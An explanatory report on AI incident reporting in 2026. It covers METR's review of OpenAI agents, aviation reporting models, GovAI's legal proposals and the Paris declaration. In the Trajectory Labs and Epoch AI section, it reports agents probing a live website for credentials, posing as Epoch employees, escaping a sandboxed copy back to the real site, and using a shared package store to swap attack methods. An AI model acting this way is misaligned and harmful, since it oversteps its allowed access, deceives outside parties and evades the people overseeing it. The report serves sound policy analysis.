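METR could describe the general terms of its access, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private version of the report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. Readers have to trust METR's statement that, apart from the redactions the report mentions, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

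METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It needed the models because it had a few weeks to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and it delegated much of the reading to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". METR also says it worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

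### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

In October 2026, two organisations ended up with separate records of the same failure. Trajectory Labs, which tests AI models for safety, gave agents an impossible task to see how they would respond. It told them never to give up on retrieving the official answers to problems that don't exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Trajectory identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not independently verified this, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*.

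On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrators' credentials and evaluation logs. Epoch noticed and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. Within three hours they had sent 487 messages, some while posing as Epoch employees, and made 36,411 requests to a page Epoch set up as bait. Trajectory found the activity when it read the agents' transcripts, and told Epoch the next morning.

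The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. On 23 October some agents worked out that they were using a copy and got back to the real site. Epoch then agreed to further tests with internet access, which began on 26 October.

Both organisations published accounts on the same day in November. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory admitted it had not asked Epoch's permission before the first test and had lacked adequate safeguards. Trajectory also described a gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave, according to Neely's *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (2026). Epoch proposed that testers obtain consent beforehand, monitor their agents during a test, and report fully afterwards.

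Neely argues that "the certainty that the other party would publish" disciplined both organisations. The incentives fit his explanation. Epoch had its own server records, so Trajectory could have delayed the bad news but not prevented it. If Trajectory had not mentioned the missing consent, Epoch could have contradicted it the same day. But Neely cites no statement from either organisation about its motives, and both had other reasons to publish. Trajectory, for example, studies misbehaving agents, so the failure was also a research result. The prospect of a second account probably had more effect on how much Trajectory admitted than on whether it published at all.

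This kind of pressure depends on whether the affected party notices the intrusion and is willing to speak about it. Hugging Face and Epoch did both, but Anthropic had no competing account to worry about in July.

The case also shows that publishing a lesson may change little. According to TecnoAndroid, the agents in Trajectory's tests used a shared store of software packages as a message board to exchange attack methods. OpenAI had described almost the same thing at Black Hat on 5 August. Trajectory now recommends strictly isolated environments even for tests unrelated to hacking, which goes further than Anthropic's August request to its outside testers. Trajectory and Irregular don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum either, so the Forum's warnings would reach them only through a member.

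### Why pilots report their mistakes

Airlines had the same problem in the 1970s. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a ridge on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

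The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began receiving the reports instead. NASA removes anything that identifies the reporter before it shares a report. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation some other way, it will still waive the penalty for a pilot who reported it within ten days and meets a few other conditions, such as a clean record for the previous five years.

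These protections work because NASA has no power to punish pilots and the waiver gives pilots a definite benefit for reporting. Removing a name also usually hides who wrote the report, because there are so many pilots. And the waiver doesn't cover accidents, so it rarely deprives an injured person of anything.

Removing a company's name from a report hides much less than removing a pilot's, because there are so few frontier developers. A pilot who makes a mistake can report it personally, whereas an engineer who notices an agent misbehaving usually has to persuade managers and lawyers to tell anyone outside the company. Pilots mostly fear losing their licence, which the FAA can promise not to take, but a regulator has little control over the lawsuits, customers and investors that a developer fears.

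The closest match to NASA's system would be a reporting channel for individual employees. OpenAI's on-call staff could have used one on 27 June, and an outside reader might have seen the danger that OpenAI's leaders missed. But an employee who described a confidential experiment would still risk being identified, because only a few colleagues may know about it.

The FAA also has a programme that lets an airline avoid a fine if it discloses an unintentional violation before the agency learns of it, stops the violation at once and agrees to a lasting fix. The FAA licenses airlines and inspects them regularly, so it can check the fix and has some chance of discovering violations that an airline hides. But no authority has comparable access to AI developers.

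### GovAI's proposals and the problem of immunity

In September 2026, GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, recommended seven changes to the reporting laws in the EU and US states. The cases and difficulties in the table are illustrations and do not come from GovAI.

| Proposal | A 2026 case where it could have helped | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI's finding of 27 June | Developers may have tens of thousands of minor events |
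| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's intrusions | Firms must monitor experiments as closely as products |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | The Hugging Face attack | Few qualified investigators work outside the companies |
| Make agents easier to attribute | The attempts on Library and Archives Canada | An agent that ignores its limits may also hide its identity |
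| Specify what data developers must keep | Anthropic's January break-in, found in old transcripts | Some customers want nothing stored |
| Try out safe harbours | Google's May breach | Immunity may protect negligence |
| Require repair plans, follow-up and shared lessons | The second message board, in October | A regulator needs staff who can check the repairs |

The Frontier Model Forum disagrees with the first proposal. It argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better, because a broad duty to report them would make serious cases harder to spot and discourage firms from sharing early warnings with one another. The Forum's members would have to comply with that duty, so they have an interest in keeping it narrow. But the concern about volume is reasonable, given how many incidents the companies are already investigating. A law could require a full report only when an agent got past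 a control and reached, or nearly reached, an outside system. For all other incidents, it could require a regular count.

Independent investigation would fix the main weakness of METR's reviews, because an investigator with legal powers could decide which dates and documents to examine. Unlike METR, the investigator would not need to worry about being invited back.

Safe harbours are harder to design, because a developer that can escape any penalty by reporting an incident has less reason to prevent it, for example by checking that a test isn't connected to the internet. Suppose the fine for an incident is 100 and the authorities catch 30% of the firms that hide one, so hiding costs 30 on average. Careful testing costs 10 and lowers the chance of an incident from 60% to 20%, which saves the firm 12 in expected fines (0.4 × 30), so the firm tests carefully. Full immunity would persuade the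 firm to report incidents, but it would also remove this saving, and the firm would stop testing carefully. If a firm that reports pays a reduced fine of 28, reporting is still cheaper than hiding, and careful testing still saves 11.2, which is more than it costs. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made the general argument for such discounts in 1994.

However, a discount on fines may not be worth much to AI developers, because they have more to fear from lawsuits. Protection against lawsuits would be a much stronger incentive, but victims such as Hugging Face would lose their right to compensation.

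US law stops people who sue over a plane crash from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about its cause as evidence, although they can still prove the facts in other ways. A similar compromise for AI incidents would keep a report's conclusions out of evidence while still letting people sue developers over their conduct.

Legislators would also have to decide which failures qualify. A rule like the FAA's, which covers only unintentional violations, would probably cover Anthropic's open connection. It is less clear whether it would cover OpenAI's decision to let the evaluation continue after the 27 June alert, because staff knew that agents were already misbehaving. Excluding such decisions would answer much of the objection about negligence. But firms would still have a strong reason to hide these decisions, which may be the ones other developers most need to hear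 about.

### The Paris commitments

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed a declaration in Paris that includes a commitment to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The signatories recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents and early signs of serious harm. The text explicitly includes sharing between AI companies.

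The declaration's signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but they don't promise to create one. The declaration sets no deadline and names no body to receive reports. It also doesn't address the lack of safe harbours or competition law, the two legal obstacles that governments are best placed to remove. Governments commit more firmly to whistleblowers, promising them secure and confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks.

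OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face signed the Paris Call, but Google, Meta, the US and China did not, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Government.nl lists nine countries as signatories, including Japan and the UK, while Stanciuc lists six. Google and Meta do cooperate in other ways, since both belong to the Frontier Model Forum and took part in METR's pilot. Those arrangements let them share information without becoming the subject of a public report.

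The declaration is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, did not object to its contents but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* The Frontier Model Forum's agreement has a similar weakness, because nobody outside the membership can check whether a company shared a failure its rivals needed to know about.
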